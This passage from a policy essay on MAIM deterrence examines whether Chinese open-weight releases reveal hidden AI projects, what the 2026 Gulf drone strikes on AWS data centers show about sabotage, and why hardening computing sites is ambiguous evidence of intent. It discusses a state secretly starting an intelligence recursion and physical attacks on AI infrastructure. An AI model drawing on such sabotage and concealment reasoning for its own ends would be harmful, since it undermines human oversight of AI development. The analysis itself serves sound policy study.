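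If threats were making Chinese AI more secretive, its leading companies would probably publish less. Many still release open-weight models, and Chinese writers present this openness as a strength. The ChinAI newsletter carries an editorial by the board of Beijing Cultural Review, a magazine influential among Chinese intellectuals. The board contrasts DeepSeek's open approach with the "monopolistic tech capital" of the United States, and says that cheap models running on local computers have eased worries about privacy and security. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter, considers some of the editorial's comparisons too crude. Still, Chinese authors describe openness as a distinctively Chinese virtue, which would make a sudden turn to secrecy awkward to explain.

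Arnold agrees that Chinese open models give American agencies some transparency. Foreign researchers can test these models to estimate what they can do. The technical papers that often come with them describe how the developers trained them, which can reveal algorithmic improvements that satellite pictures of data centers would not show.

Open-weight releases are good evidence that China as a whole is not hiding its AI, but weak evidence about the few projects that would matter most for MAIM. A company releases a model only after training it, and can keep a stronger one for itself. It could start an intelligence recursion, MAIM's main red line, without releasing anything, or release an older model while the recursion was under way.

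Open release also has a defensive side effect, since sabotage cannot take away a model that people have already downloaded. This makes publishing a model the cheapest form of hardening, though it protects only what a company has already built and also helps competitors. Commercial reasons are enough to explain open release, because the companies want users and influence abroad and free models attract both.

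### The Gulf war and its lessons

The 2026 war in the Gulf is the first real test of how governments react to attacks on their data centers. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls the March 1 drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites the first documented case of anyone deliberately targeting such commercial data centers in a military operation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, Iran said it chose the site in Bahrain because Amazon hosts American military work there, and Amazon declined to comment on the claim.

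Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) observes that the industry had prepared for intruders but not for drones or missiles. Amazon had also prepared for accidents by dividing each region into zones with their own power and cooling, so that customers could keep working if one failed. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Data centers need more separation to survive an attack than a fire, because an enemy can choose to hit several sites at once.

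More than six months later, the damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Delaney estimates that an attack on an AI project must cause about that much delay to count as successful, so this suggests that physical attacks can do more than MIRI argues. Amazon could tell its customers to move their data to other regions, though, while a project that needed one very large site could not have moved. But a government determined to finish such a project might have rebuilt faster than a company in a war zone.

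Emirati officials responded much as MAIM's critics would predict, raising the possibility of building data centers underground and placing drone defenses near computing sites. Building underground would add to an already enormous cost, and AI centers are usually much larger than the cloud facilities that Iran hit. The officials were reacting to actual bombardment by a neighbor, so their response does not show that a threat alone would have the same effect.

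Chinese media followed the attacks closely, but much of their coverage came from the American network CNN. Goldman's CNN analysis, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), described the centers as a newly exposed weakness. Phoenix TV's *美伊战事新变化：数据中心成为重点打击目标* (2026) ("A new turn in the US-Iran war: data centers become key targets") relayed CNN's reporting that the two sides had hit at least five. China News Service also summarized CNN, in *伊朗屡次打击美资数据中心，后者竟是美军“七寸”？* (2026) ("Iran repeatedly strikes US-funded data centers; are they the US military's 'seven inches'?"). The "seven inches" is the spot where a snake is easiest to kill.

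Tencent Tech's *亚马逊巴林数据中心又被炸了，中东算力战争开打* (2026) ("Amazon's Bahrain data center bombed again as the Middle East computing war begins") says that data centers are physical facilities that nobody can hide. A popular commentary on the website china.com, *专家：数据中心正在成为导弹的靶子* (2026) ("Expert: data centers are becoming missile targets"), argues that the centers are legitimate targets because the American military depends on commercial clouds. Both articles concern American companies in the Gulf, and neither discusses whether China should protect its own centers. The china.com piece is also weak evidence of official thinking.

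Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) describes an April 12 Guangming Daily article by Zhao Lei and Liu Ning of China's National Defense University on the growing connection between fighting forces and the supplies that sustain them. They listed data centers among the important targets, alongside ports, pipelines and power infrastructure. Other Chinese authors, Tian and Wang, recommended distributed command and backup decision-making centers so that an army could keep fighting after losing some of them. This is an argument for hardening, though it concerns wartime military command and not the training of AI models.

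Other published lessons had little to do with computing. The five lessons the PLA posted on social media about the American and Israeli strikes on Iran included self-reliance and the danger of an "enemy within", according to The Cipher Brief. Experts thought the list was meant for several audiences, including the West. *150 Days of Iran War* (2026), from the Singapore international studies school RSIS, finds that Chinese analysts mainly saw weaknesses in Trump's leadership, American military capabilities and the alliance system. It adds that Beijing may now feel more confident about taking a firm stance. If so, an American threat of sabotage would do less to restrain it.

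The war also gives China a good, ordinary reason to protect its computing centers. War on the Rocks' *Gathering Clouds* recommends dispersing data and computing power to complicate an enemy's targeting. Its author handles defense policy for Microsoft in Asia and acknowledges a commercial interest in the argument. But a Chinese officer preparing for a war over Taiwan could reach the same conclusion without any interest in superintelligence.

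This makes it harder to follow Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal to treat hardening as evidence of hostile intentions. If China buried a large computing center next year, American analysts would need to know whether the builders feared missiles in a Taiwan war, expected American sabotage, or wanted to finish a dangerous project undisturbed. The construction would look the same in each case, and although analysts would learn more from knowing what the center was computing, only spies or inspectors admitted by Beijing could tell them.
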